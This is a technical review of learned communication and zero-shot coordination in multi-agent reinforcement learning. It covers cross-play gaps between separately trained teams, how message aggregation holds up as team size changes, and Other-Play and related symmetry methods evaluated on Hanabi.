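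The contrastive teams' results also show that agreement within a team poorly predicts agreement between teams. When teammates received the same observations in Find-Goal, the contrastive agents' messages had a similarity of 0.92, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.50 for differentiable learning. Yet when agents were paired with partners from a separately trained team, the contrastive pairs finished only about seven steps sooner than the differentiable pairs.

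### Misread messages or clashing habits

Agents can fail with partners they didn't train with even when they exchange no messages. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, trained pairs of agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points for delivering soup. The cooks have no channel for messages and no hidden information to report, since each receives the full state of the kitchen, its own role and a clock as input.

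Agents trained with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent learning method, scored 18.49 with their own partners but averaged 2.99 with ten unfamiliar ones. These ten were more varied than agents from other runs of the same training would have been: four were trained by reinforcement learning, four imitated demonstrations and two followed hand-written rules. The same ten partners scored 12.8 with untrained versions of the agents, so training had made the agents worse partners for them. The drop was largest with the two hand-written partners, from an average of 63.5 with the untrained agents to 11.5 with the trained ones. The cooks also spent 28 per cent of the time colliding or blocking each other, up from 10 per cent before training.

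Luo and Li contrast this with Disco103, a learning rule itself produced by machine learning. Its agents scored 9.96 with the same strangers, which the researchers attribute to more flexible behaviour. But they scored only 2.81 with their own partners, and they too did worse with strangers than before training. They may have interfered less with strangers because they had learned less. Their cross-play gap, the score with their own partners minus the score with strangers, is −7.15, which on its own would wrongly suggest that they are outstanding partners.

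When agents both act and send messages, a team of strangers may score poorly because their habits of action clash or because they misunderstand each other's messages. One way to separate these causes is to repeat the test with teams trained without a communication channel. If those teams score about as well with strangers, clashing habits are unlikely to explain a large drop in teams that use messages. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* made this comparison with teams of four hunting prey on an 18-by-18 grid. It tested mixtures ranging from four agents trained together to one agent from each of four separate runs, with 25,000 episodes per mixture. As the mixing increased, scores fell only slightly for teams without messages, moderately for teams taught a human-written language, and clearly for teams that had developed their own messages.

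The comparison suggests that messages are the cause, but it is not conclusive, and the paper says the two causes are hard to separate. Agents with a channel can learn closer teamwork, such as heading for prey that only a partner has seen, which gives them more habits that can clash with a new partner's. The no-message teams also performed worst to begin with, so their performance had less room to fall.

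Another control scrambles the messages by replacing each one with a message that the same sender sent at another moment. This keeps the frequency of each symbol but removes its connection to the situation. If two separately trained agents score the same as before, their messages were not helping. If the score falls, the receiver had understood something, and if it rises, the messages had been misleading the receiver. In the three-message game with equally common intents, scrambling would lower the score of partners that trained together from 1 to 1/3 and raise the score of a pair that agrees on nothing from 0 to 1/3.

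Scrambling messages is also useful before cross-play, because it shows whether a team depends on its messages at all. Chauhan and Bera ran a second task in which two simulated humanoids carry an object by fixed handles. No channel raised success by more than 0.001 over silence, since each agent could sense through the object where its partner was going. Cross-play on such a task could reveal clashing movements but hardly any misread messages.

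The most direct control replaces only the sender, which happens automatically in a referential game because the sender does nothing except send messages. Such a test measures what Kim calls zero-shot mutual intelligibility, which is whether the meanings of signals match between separately trained populations, as opposed to whether the agents' behaviour is compatible. *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities* (2026) tested a sender that had learned to signal about sounds to a receiver that saw images. When this sender was paired with a receiver from an all-audio team, accuracy fell to chance before any further training.

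When the sender also moves, the experimenter can let the receiver's usual partner do the moving while a stranger's network, fed the same observations, supplies the messages. The reverse swap is possible too. Let $J_{am}$ be the receiver's score when its partner's actions come from team a and the messages from team m, and let the receiver belong to team 1. The loss from a complete stranger then splits into

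$$J_{11}-J_{22}=(J_{11}-J_{12})+(J_{11}-J_{21})-(J_{11}-J_{12}-J_{21}+J_{22}).$$

The first bracket is the loss from foreign messages alone, the second is the loss from foreign actions alone, and the third corrects for overlap. Luo and Li use the same arithmetic to separate an agent's progress from its partner's by swapping trained and untrained versions one at a time. Suppose the four scores are 0.90 with the usual partner, 0.40 with foreign messages, 0.70 with foreign actions and 0.35 with both. The total loss of 0.55 is then 0.50 from messages plus 0.20 from actions, minus an overlap of 0.15. The split is only approximate in practice, because a network from another team may encounter situations that never arose with its own team.

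The task of the observer and the ground vehicle avoids much of this difficulty, since the two cannot touch or block each other and can pass on the goal only by message. The fall from 98.0 to 14.4 per cent must therefore come from the messages. Chauhan and Bera checked this without a vehicle by building a lookup table from one team's messages to sectors. The table gave the right sector for 53.5 per cent of that team's messages, compared with 44.5 per cent for always choosing the most common sector. It was right for only 27.1 per cent of other teams' messages.

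The researchers also tested whether the teams' codes differed only in their labels. The best single relabelling they found for each pair recovered 17 per cent of the cross-play gap, while a deliberately meaningless relabelling recovered 9 per cent. Using different relabellings at different stages of an episode recovered slightly less than the best single one, probably because few episodes lasted long enough to provide data for the later stages. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 77 per cent of the gap remained after the best relabelling. A better procedure might find a better match, but the codes appear to differ in how they divide up sectors and steering directions as well as in which symbol stands for what.

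## Adding or removing team members

The cross-play tests changed who was in a team but kept its size fixed. Teams also grow and shrink, for example when a warehouse buys more robots or a robot breaks down. A receiver that learned to interpret messages from three teammates may then get messages from six, and it can make mistakes even if all six use the code it knows.

A new team member may be a copy of an existing agent or a stranger trained elsewhere. A copy has the same network weights and therefore the same code, so it adds messages without changing what any message means. A stranger has learned a different code, which creates the relabelling problem even if the stranger replaces an existing member and the team stays the same size.

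Most research on team size concerns copies of the same agent. In *TarMAC* (2018), an early system in which agents learn whose messages to attend to, all the agents shared one set of weights. Koirala and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, assume that all their robots have the same policy architecture and communication protocol, and note that this lets the team size vary. According to *Beyond tokens*, language-model agents built on the same model can exchange internal vectors without extra training, while agents built on different models need a learned alignment.

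### Ways of combining messages

A typical neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, so a receiver needs a way to combine its incoming messages. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) lists the usual choices. The receiver can join the messages end to end, sum or average them, or weight them unequally, often with a mechanism called attention.

Suppose three senders each watch one room and send 1 if they see smoke and 0 if they don't. Three copies of these senders then join the team, so the receiver gets six messages.

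If the receiver joins messages end to end, going from three senders to six increases its input from three numbers to six, and its network has no weights for the last three. The designer could reserve six places from the start and fill the empty ones with zeros, but zero already means "no smoke". The weights for the spare places would also stay untrained while only three agents were sending.

Sums, averages and attention all produce a single number here, whatever the team size. Attention gives each message a score $s_i$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

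$$w_i=\frac{\exp(s_i/\theta)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j/\theta)}$$

The temperature $\theta$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. If a smoke report scores 2, any other message scores 0 and the temperature is 1, the receiver gets these values:

| | 1 of 3 senders reports smoke | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Attention | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

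When a team grows from three senders to six, whether summing or averaging still works depends on the task. If the receiver must sound an alarm when anyone sees smoke, a summing receiver can learn to react to anything above 0.5, which still works with six senders. An averaging receiver might learn a threshold of 0.25, because three senders never produce an average between 0 and 0.33. It would then ignore a single report out of six. If the receiver must instead order an evacuation when most rooms have smoke, averaging works at both team sizes with a threshold of 0.5. A summing receiver that learned a threshold of 1.5 would order an evacuation after two reports out of six. Six senders can also produce sums of up to 6, twice the largest value in training, and neural networks are often unreliable on inputs outside the range they trained on.

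Losing a member can cause similar errors. The averaging method in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces a missing message with zeros but still divides by the full number of agents. If all three senders see smoke and send a 1, but one message goes missing, the average falls from 1 to 0.67 even though both messages that arrived were 1.

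With attention, a single message loses influence as the team grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that if all scores lie between $m$ and $M$, no message among $n$ can have a weight above

$$\frac{1}{n}\exp\Big(\frac{M-m}{\theta}\Big).$$

The lone smoke report would have a weight of only 0.07 among 100 senders. Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention focused on the largest item at those sizes but spread over the others as the sets grew.

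Lowering the temperature can counteract this. In the smoke example, a temperature of 0.69 would bring the value for one report out of six back to 0.79. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tested the idea on tables of cards. A temperature tuned for 8 cards failed at 48 or more, and one tuned for 32 failed at 256 or more. When the temperature fell as the logarithm of the number of competing pairs grew, the answers were right at every size tested, up to 364 cards. Receivers that use attention rely on the same formula, although neither study involved agents sending messages.

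The method that works best for one team size may not be usable for another. *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (2023) compared averaging and summing agents' vectors with processing each vector separately and then joining the results. Joining worked best, but its output length depends on the number of agents.

### Codes that fit one team size

Agents can also adapt the code to the number of senders. *Scalability of Message Encoding Techniques for Continuous Communication* (Vanneste, Somers and colleagues, 2023) studies a game in which each agent receives one of two labels, drawn from a larger pool, and must say how many teammates have the same one. With three agents, each receives two messages. If the receiver averaged them, evenly spaced messages on a line would be ambiguous, since 1 and 3 have the same average as 2 and 2.

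One team with eight possible labels solved this by placing its messages along a curve. Each message was a list of four numbers, but the agents used only two. One rose roughly exponentially along the curve and the other roughly logarithmically, so nearly all 36 possible pairs of messages had clearly different averages.

In a team of six, each agent would average five messages, with 120 possible combinations. Nothing in training with three agents keeps those averages distinguishable, so agents in a larger team of copies could confuse them even though each message kept its meaning. This is an inference, because Vanneste and colleagues trained a new team for each size and did not change any team's size after training.

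With three labels, their averaging teams scored 1.00 with 3 agents, 0.93 with 8, 0.56 with 16 and 0.38 with 24. Their attention teams scored 1.00, 0.86, 0.49 and 0.36 at the same sizes. The decline shows that larger teams are harder to train on this game, which also has more possible answers as the team grows. It does not measure how well a code transfers.

### Training at one size and testing at another

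An early transfer test came from Agarwal, Kumar and Sycara (2019), in *Learning Transferable Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Teams*. They trained five agents with shared weights, which combined learned messages by attention, and then ran copies in teams of two to eight without further training. The agents had to occupy separate landmarks (coverage), form a regular polygon around a landmark (formation) or spread out evenly along a line. The success rates, in per cent, when every agent could message every other were:

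| Team size | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (training) | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 89 | 95 | 93 | 98 | 83 | 65 | 41 |
| Formation | 1 | 9 | 98 | 100 | 91 | 21 | 1 |
| Line | 0 | 0 | 57 | 99 | 81 | 45 | 16 |

The policies still worked with one extra member but mostly failed with three. Teams of two and three did well at coverage but almost always failed at the other two tasks. We can't tell from these scores how much of the loss came from the messages, because the task changes with the size of the team. Five agents that have learned to form a pentagon may understand each other perfectly in a team of eight and still not know how to form an octagon.

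In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four copies of a small language model and tested them with up to sixteen copies. In one task, each agent receives a private number, and the team succeeds if any member submits the complete sorted list. The agents choose when to send and read messages. By the end of training, most teams had settled on one broadcast per agent, and the agents almost always sent their own number before reading anyone else's.

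Teams of four succeeded 93 per cent of the time, against 35 per cent for a version trained to imitate its own successful runs. The lead was 80 percentage points with six agents, 53 with eight and 18 with twelve. Every version struggled with sixteen agents.

Jha and colleagues attribute this decline to the difficulty of collecting every number in a larger team. If an agent receives and correctly records each teammate's number with probability $q$, it has the whole list with probability $q^{N-1}$ in a team of $N$. With $q$ at 0.95, this is 86 per cent for four agents and 46 per cent for sixteen. Agents must also learn to wait for all their teammates, however many there are, instead of always waiting for three. Unfamiliar symbols cannot explain the decline, since the agents wrote in English. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact results could change with another.

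A large team can score well even when its messages don't help. In their second task, each agent searches its own copy of a maze, and the team wins when any agent finds the exit. With six agents, the communicating team beat agents that had trained and searched alone by 7 points. The lead fell to under 1 point with eight agents and disappeared with sixteen, because that many independent searchers almost always find the exit anyway. A test of transfer therefore needs a comparison without messages at every team size.

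Other recent policies have transferred to much larger teams. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) trained agents on a rail network with 52 nodes and ran them on one with 349. The agents used graph networks, which combine information along the connections between nodes. They performed about as well as a standard method trained on the larger network for roughly a week.

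*Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) applied policies for teams of 4 robots to teams of 12. On a task scored by the material delivered, its method completed 67 per cent, while two alternatives completed 45 and 32 per cent, though results varied widely between runs. On a prey-capture task, its method and the better alternative performed about the same, at 68 and 67 per cent respectively.

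Those robots observed only their three nearest neighbours, so each one's input stayed the same size when the team tripled. The same approach works for messages. In Goarin, Zhou and Loianno (2026), *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning*, each robot exchanges messages with at most two neighbours, so it doesn't have to combine more messages as the team grows. This suits only tasks that robots can solve with local information. When Agarwal and colleagues let agents message only those within a certain distance, coverage with eight agents rose from 41 to 74 per cent, but formation with six agents fell from 91 to 34 per cent.

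There is still little direct evidence on how changing team size affects learned codes. Most of these studies measure task performance without checking whether receivers still interpret messages correctly, and the language models did not have to invent their words. A more direct test would build a lookup table from messages to meanings at one team size and check it at another, as Chauhan and Bera did between seeds.

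### What training on several sizes can fix

Training on several team sizes helps a receiver learn which features of its input depend on the number of senders. In the smoke example, an averaging receiver that trained with both three and six senders would learn a threshold below 0.17. If that threshold were 0.1, the receiver would still miss a single report from a team of twelve senders.

Agarwal and colleagues trained agents in teams of three, then five, seven and ten, adding agents once the team succeeded often enough. In the coverage task, when agents could only exchange messages within a limited distance, a team of six trained from scratch succeeded 5 per cent of the time, while the team grown in stages reached 85 per cent with ten agents. Because this team kept training at each new size, the result shows that a small team's policy is a good starting point but doesn't show that one fixed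 policy works at every size.

Varying the team size during training does not make codes less arbitrary. If all the copies relabel their messages in the same way, their reward on a free channel stays the same at every team size, and so does their average reward across sizes. Two developers could therefore both train on every size from two to a hundred and still end up with incompatible codes.

Suppose the three senders that join the smoke detectors were trained separately from the original three, and send 0 for smoke and 1 for no smoke. If there is no smoke anywhere, the original senders all transmit 0 and the new ones all transmit 1. If every room is full of smoke, the original senders all transmit 1 and the new ones all transmit 0. The receiver gets three ones and three zeros either way, so any sum, average or attention weighting that ignores who sent each message gives the same result in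 both cases.

An experimenter can separate the two problems by comparing three teams: three agents, six copies of those agents, and a team of six in which half the members come from another training run. Comparing the first two teams shows the effect of size, and comparing the last two shows the effect of strangers. Copying itself reduces performance if the original agents had learned different roles. *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) took one agent from a team of four and filled teams with its copies. Four copies earned 7.07 per cent less reward than the original four agents, and five copies earned 3.60 per cent less than five agents that had trained together.

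The mixed teams of four in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* provide evidence of how unfamiliar teammates alone affect performance. The number of agents never changed, so the mixed teams' lower scores cannot be due to extra messages.

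## Other-Play: training against relabelled partners

Ordinary training leaves a team's message code arbitrary because the team would earn the same reward if it relabelled its messages. In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play, a training method that randomly shuffles the labels each agent's partner uses. A convention that depends on particular labels then fails during training, so the agents have to look for one that doesn't depend on them.

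### The lever game

Suppose two strangers must each pull one of ten levers without seeing what the other does. They score 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers have no names that both of them know, so neither can do better than pick at random, and they match one time in ten.

If the reward for one lever is lowered to 0.9, self-play still settles on one of the other nine, because partners that train together can always match and 1 is more than 0.9. But separate runs settle on different levers, so two agents from different runs match one time in nine and average 0.11. They would average 0.9 if both chose the 0.9 lever. Each agent can find that lever without a shared label, because no other lever has the same reward.

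Agents trained with Other-Play choose the 0.9 lever. Hu and colleagues ran both methods with 30 seeds. The self-play agents learned to earn 1 with their own partners but failed to coordinate with strangers, while the Other-Play agents earned 0.9 with both. Strangers should choose the odd lever even if its reward is lower than 0.9, as long as it is above 0.11.

Training with many partners doesn't lead to the same answer. Treutlein and colleagues consider an agent trained to do as well as possible with a population of self-play agents. Those partners never pull the 0.9 lever, so the agent's best reply is to choose at random among the other nine.

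### What the method maximises

Let $\phi$ be a one-to-one relabelling of the states, observations and actions of a Dec-POMDP. It is a symmetry if, for all states $s$ and $s'$, joint actions $a$, observations $o$ and agents $i$,

$$\begin{aligned}P(\phi(s')\mid\phi(s),\phi(a))&=P(s'\mid s,a),\\ O_i(\phi(o)\mid\phi(s),\phi(a))&=O_i(o\mid s,a),\\ R(\phi(s),\phi(a))&=R(s,a).\end{aligned}$$

Here $P$ gives the probability of each next state, $O_i$ gives the probability of each observation for agent $i$, and $R$ is the reward. Treutlein and colleagues also require the relabelling to preserve the probability of each starting state. Swapping the cup and the key throughout the referential game is therefore a symmetry only if both come up equally often.

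Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach the middle of a room. Flipping the map from left to right changes nothing, as long as the commands "left" and "right" are also swapped. In the lever game, the symmetries are the 362,880 ways to shuffle the nine levers worth 1. The lever worth 0.9 stays where it is because moving it would change the rewards.

A symmetry also turns one policy into another. If $\pi$ takes action $a$ after some history, the relabelled policy $\phi(\pi)$ takes action $\phi(a)$ after the relabelled history, with the same probability. Write $\Phi$ for the set of all symmetries. Self-play maximises $J(\pi_1,\pi_2)$, whereas Other-Play maximises

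$$J_{OP}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))\big],$$

the expected reward when the second agent's labels go through a symmetry that the program picks at random, with every symmetry equally likely.

The formula shuffles only one agent's labels, but it gives the same score as shuffling both agents' labels independently. The proof has two steps. First, relabelling both agents in the same way leaves their score unchanged, just as a sender and receiver can both swap A and C. For any symmetry $\psi$, then,

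$$J(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2))=J\big(\psi(\pi_1),\psi(\phi(\pi_2))\big).$$

This holds for every $\psi$, so it also holds on average when the program picks $\psi$ at random.

Second, applying one symmetry after another gives a symmetry. Hold $\psi$ fixed and let $\phi$ run through the whole of $\Phi$. The combination of the two also runs through the whole of $\Phi$, and it reaches each member exactly once, because $\psi$ can be undone. If $\phi$ is random, the combination is therefore equally random whatever $\psi$ is, and an independent random symmetry $\phi'$ can take its place:

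$$J_{OP}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\psi,\phi'\sim\Phi}\big[J(\psi(\pi_1),\phi'(\pi_2))\big].$$

On the right-hand side, each agent plays a uniform mixture of the relabelled versions of its policy, drawing one at random. Two developers without shared labels are in the same position, since neither can control which version their training produces. The Other-Play score of a policy is the average score the two developers' agents would get together if each developer's training produced that policy or a relabelled version of it.

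In the lever game, one policy is for both agents to pull the third of the nine levers worth 1. The mixture of this policy's relabelled versions is a random pick among the nine, so it scores 1/9 on average. Relabelling doesn't change the policy of pulling the 0.9 lever, which still scores 0.9.

Hu and colleagues conclude that if one developer uses Other-Play, the other cannot do better than to use it too. They also conclude that no other pair of methods in which each is a best response to the other would score higher. Their argument assumes that Other-Play has only one best policy.

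### The training procedure

A program can estimate the average over all symmetries by sampling. At the start of each episode, it draws a random symmetry for each agent and keeps it until the episode ends. It translates everything the agent observes into that agent's shuffled labels, then translates the agent's chosen action back before carrying it out. The learning algorithm updates the policy from the shared reward as usual. Over many episodes, each agent learns to play well with all the relabelled versions of its partner.

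For example, if one agent's shuffle swaps levers 3 and 7, the agent pulls lever 3 whenever its network outputs "7". Its partner has a different shuffle, so the two rarely match if both always choose "7". Neither shuffle moves the 0.9 lever, so they match every time they both choose it.

The translation happens outside the learning algorithm, so developers can add it to any self-play method. Each developer needs only one training run, because the unfamiliar partners are relabelled copies of the agent's own partner. But someone has to give the program a list of symmetries. Bullard and colleagues later removed this requirement with a method that learns the symmetries.

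### Why a free channel stays useless

Consider a referential game with two equally common intents, the cup and the key, and two messages, A and B, that carry no penalty. Swapping the messages is a symmetry of this game. Suppose both agents use A for the cup and B for the key. The receiver is always right in the half of training episodes where the agents' labels are shuffled the same way, and always wrong in the other half, where one agent's labels are swapped relative to the other's. The code therefore scores 1/2 on average, and so does the opposite code.

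A receiver that ignores the channel and always names the cup also scores 1/2, so Other-Play gives the agents no reason to use the channel. If the cup comes up 60 per cent of the time, always naming it scores 0.6 while either code still scores 0.5, so the agents do better by ignoring the channel. With three or more intents, a penalty for wrong answers, like the one the fetching robot faces, has the same effect.

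A larger vocabulary doesn't help. When all M messages are interchangeable, a random shuffle makes each of them equally likely to arrive, whatever the sender saw. The message then carries no information about the intent, so the receiver can do no better than guess the most common intent.

Every training method has the same limit as Other-Play. Without shared labels, a method can't treat A and B differently. If it produces one code from one description of the task, it must produce the swapped code when A and B are swapped in that description. Both descriptions are equally likely, so the receiver faces the same random shuffle as before.

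Treutlein and colleagues prove a general version of this result for developers who use the same learning method on randomly renamed copies of the task. Regardless of the amount of training or the size of the networks, the highest expected score any method can reach equals the highest Other-Play score, which is 1/2 for the cup and the key.

The limit applies only if the strangers share no labels and have no time to adapt. Suppose the sender and receiver play ten rounds, and after each one both see the intent and the receiver's guess. In the first round, the receiver is right half the time. Both players then know which intent that message stood for, so the other message must stand for the other intent. If they keep to that code, they get the remaining nine rounds right and average 95 per cent. Other-Play can learn this strategy because each agent's shuffle stays fixed for the whole episode.

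Messages are not always interchangeable. Bullard and colleagues say that agents in their setting can communicate when they first meet because messages have costs and some intents are more common than others.

### The Hanabi results

Each hint in Hanabi must be true and uses one of the team's eight hint tokens. A team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25 for five colours with five ranks each. Players must play a colour's 1 before its 2, so the ranks are not interchangeable, but the colours are. Hu and colleagues used the 120 ways of shuffling the colours as their set of symmetries.

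They added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), at the time the best reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi in self-play. Some of their agents also had an auxiliary task, which was to predict whether a card was playable, safe to discard or unknown. The researchers trained twelve agents for each combination of methods, using four network designs with three seeds each. The average scores were:

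| Training | With own partner | With strangers | With strangers, worst agent removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD and auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD, auxiliary task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

In Hanabi, Other-Play raised agents' scores with separately trained partners from 2.52 to 15.32 and barely lowered their scores with their own partners. In the lever game, by contrast, agents had to give up a tenth of their reward. Hanabi evidently has strategies that are about as good as the best self-play strategies and depend less on particular colours.

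The auxiliary task alone helped even more than Other-Play alone, although it doesn't shuffle any labels. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on the facts that hints reveal and on confident predictions. Agents that rely on a hint's literal content have less need to give it a private meaning. Adding Other-Play to the auxiliary task gained another 4.4 points.

The score of 2.52 may exaggerate how badly self-play agents usually play with unfamiliar partners, because these agents differed in network design as well as in random seed. Hu and colleagues also downloaded existing self-play agents that differed only in seed. The one they selected for its cross-play results averaged 20.99 with the others. Network design also mattered with Other-Play. Agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with each other, while those with more complicated networks developed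 a wider range of strategies.

Agents can also score well with strangers while relying on arbitrary conventions. The researchers trained two separate populations of four agents, pairing agents at random within each. Agents from different populations scored about 20 together, even though they attached different meanings to colour hints. They did well only because they seldom gave such hints.

### The test with people

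Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with the downloaded self-play agent. They were told nothing about either bot, and the order of the bots alternated between players. To reduce the effect of luck, two people played each deck, one with each bot.

People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives, which ends the game early, in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. Across the 20 decks used with both agents, the Other-Play agent did better on 15, worse on three and equally well on two. If the agents were equally good partners, a result this lopsided would occur about 0.4 per cent of the time.

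The difference between these two bots is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of Other-Play. The test used only one agent of each kind, the two came from different training set-ups, and the Other-Play agent also had the auxiliary task. The self-play agent scored 20.99 with AI agents it hadn't trained with but 9.15 with people, which shows that a good cross-play score doesn't guarantee good play with humans.

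The averages also depend on the scoring. Under Hanabi's usual rule, a team that loses all its lives scores zero, but Hu and colleagues let such teams keep the points they had. They mention that an earlier hand-written bot averaged around 15 points with people in a separate experiment, about the same as the Other-Play agent.

In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) later retrained Other-Play agents with five seeds and tested them with a substitute for human players, a bot that imitated records of human games. The agents scored 21.77 with one another but only 8.55 with the bot. The original self-play agents scored 0.83 with the bot, though the comparison is rough because their network designs were different.

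People may also dislike a partner that helps them score. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, as partners for people. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot and generally viewed the Other-Play agent negatively.

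Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a larger study with 241 people, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. They first paired a range of Hanabi agents with each other, then tested eight of them with people. Of those eight, the Other-Play agent had scored highest with AI partners built by other methods, averaging 16.40. But people gave it low ratings for teamwork, similar to those for SmartBot, which had averaged only 10.39 with those partners. The researchers suggest that the Other-Play agent lost favour partly because it played cards it already knew were unplayable relatively often.

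### When there are several best policies

Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the argument that two developers should both use Other-Play. The method removes conventions that depend on labels, but several others may remain, and these may be incompatible. In the game with two levers and two rounds, for example, players who match in the first round can both repeat their choice or both switch levers. Either convention reaches the highest possible Other-Play score, 0.5 per game, but a player who repeats and a player who switches average −0.5 together.

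The researchers trained 320 teams with Other-Play, and the teams split almost evenly between the two conventions. Players from different teams should therefore score about 0 on average, and in the test they averaged −0.03. Adding levers can remove the problem. With ten levers, players who match in the first round have no way to agree on which of the other nine to switch to, so repeating their choice is the single best convention.

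The ten-round game on a free channel has a similar flaw. If A stood for the cup in the first round, both players could keep using it for the cup, or both could use it for the key from then on. Either convention averages 95 per cent and works under any relabelling. But a sender that follows one and a receiver that follows the other would fail in every round after the first.

In Hanabi, agents trained with SAD and Other-Play scored 23.93 with the partners they trained with and 15.32 with separately trained partners. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this gap may come from incompatible best policies rather than imperfect training.

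Results from *Off-Belief Learning* support the suggestion. Its Other-Play agents consistently learned to use rank hints to tell a partner to play a card. The researchers also trained an Other-Play agent to use colour hints instead, by giving it an extra reward for them early in training. When paired with this agent, the agents that used rank hints averaged only 4.05 points. Shuffling the colours prevents agents from giving red or blue a special meaning, but they can still learn to use either colour hints or rank hints to mean "play this card".

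Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule so that developers choose the same policy. Each developer trains several teams with Other-Play and simulates many episodes for each. A program then replaces the names in each episode's record with numbers, in order of first appearance. If both players pull the same lever twice, the record becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, whether they pull the left or the right one. If they match and then both switch, it becomes 0, 0, 1, 1. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each record into a score, and the developer keeps the team with the highest average score. The weights are arbitrary, but all the developers use the same ones, so they rank the conventions in the same way.

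A developer also has to train enough teams to find the preferred convention at least once. With K teams and two equally likely conventions, a developer misses it with probability $2^{-K}$. Two developers then average

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-2^{1-K}\big)^2$$

with each other, which is 0.125 for two teams and 0.49 for eight. In the experiment, the averages were 0.14 and 0.50.

The rule works only if the developers have agreed on the network and its weights. In tests with 20 different sets of weights, 16 favoured switching and four favoured repeating, although Treutlein and colleagues consider repeating the more reasonable convention. If these proportions hold generally, two developers who each drew their own weights would favour the same convention 68 per cent of the time and score only about 0.18 on average, however many teams they trained.

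Such an agreement is as arbitrary as deciding that A means the cup, but developers need to make it only once for many tasks, even tasks for which they share no labels. Treutlein and colleagues think it could be useful where a central authority can recommend a rule to everyone. But they consider it unsatisfactory for strangers in general, because the purpose of zero-shot coordination is to coordinate without arbitrary agreements.

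Sometimes there is no sensible way to break a tie between policies. Treutlein and colleagues describe a game in which two players try to pick the same lever in the first two rounds, and only one of them has a further task in the third. If their levers differ in the first round, one player should switch while the other stays put. Other-Play can assign the switch to one of them because the further task distinguishes the players, but nothing in the game favours either choice.

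In this game, Other-Play produced four incompatible conventions, and agents from different teams averaged 0.90 when paired. With tie-breaking over 32 teams, they averaged 1.97, close to the maximum of 2. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random again after a failed first round, because this requires no agreement about who switches. That policy averages only 1.5, so Other-Play never selects it.

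## Finding symmetries and preventing private conventions

Other-Play works only if someone gives the program a list of the task's symmetries. This is easy for Hanabi, where each of the 120 ways of shuffling the five colours is a symmetry. But designers may not know the symmetries of a larger task, and a computer search for them can take too long. Even a complete list leaves some incompatible habits, since one team can use colour hints to mean "play this card" while another uses rank hints. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that need less knowledge of the task or remove more of these habits.

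### Building symmetry into the network

An agent trained with Other-Play meets many relabelled games, but nothing forces it to treat them alike. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, changed the network itself, so that relabelling its input always relabels its output in the same way. Mathematicians call such a network equivariant. To build one from an ordinary network $\psi$, the program computes

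$$S(\psi)(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}K_g^{-1}\,\psi(L_g x),$$

where $x$ is what the agent has observed and done so far, and $G$ is a set of relabellings. For each relabelling $g$, the program relabels the input ($L_g$), runs the network and translates the output back ($K_g^{-1}$). It then averages the results.

Suppose a network plays a card with probability 0.9 after a red hint and 0.2 after a blue one, in situations that otherwise match. If $G$ contains the swap of red and blue, the averaged network plays the card with probability 0.55 after either hint. The set $G$ must also contain every combination of its members, so that relabelling the input only reorders the terms in the average.

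A designer still has to supply the relabellings, but not the full list. To save computation, Muglich and colleagues used sets of 5 and 10 colour shuffles. They trained agents on random shuffles from one of these sets and applied the average before testing. With ten shuffles, separately trained agents averaged 16.08 points in Hanabi, compared with 15.32 for Other-Play. That difference is about as large as its standard error, but the share of games in which a team lost all its lives fell more clearly, from 31 to 20 per cent.

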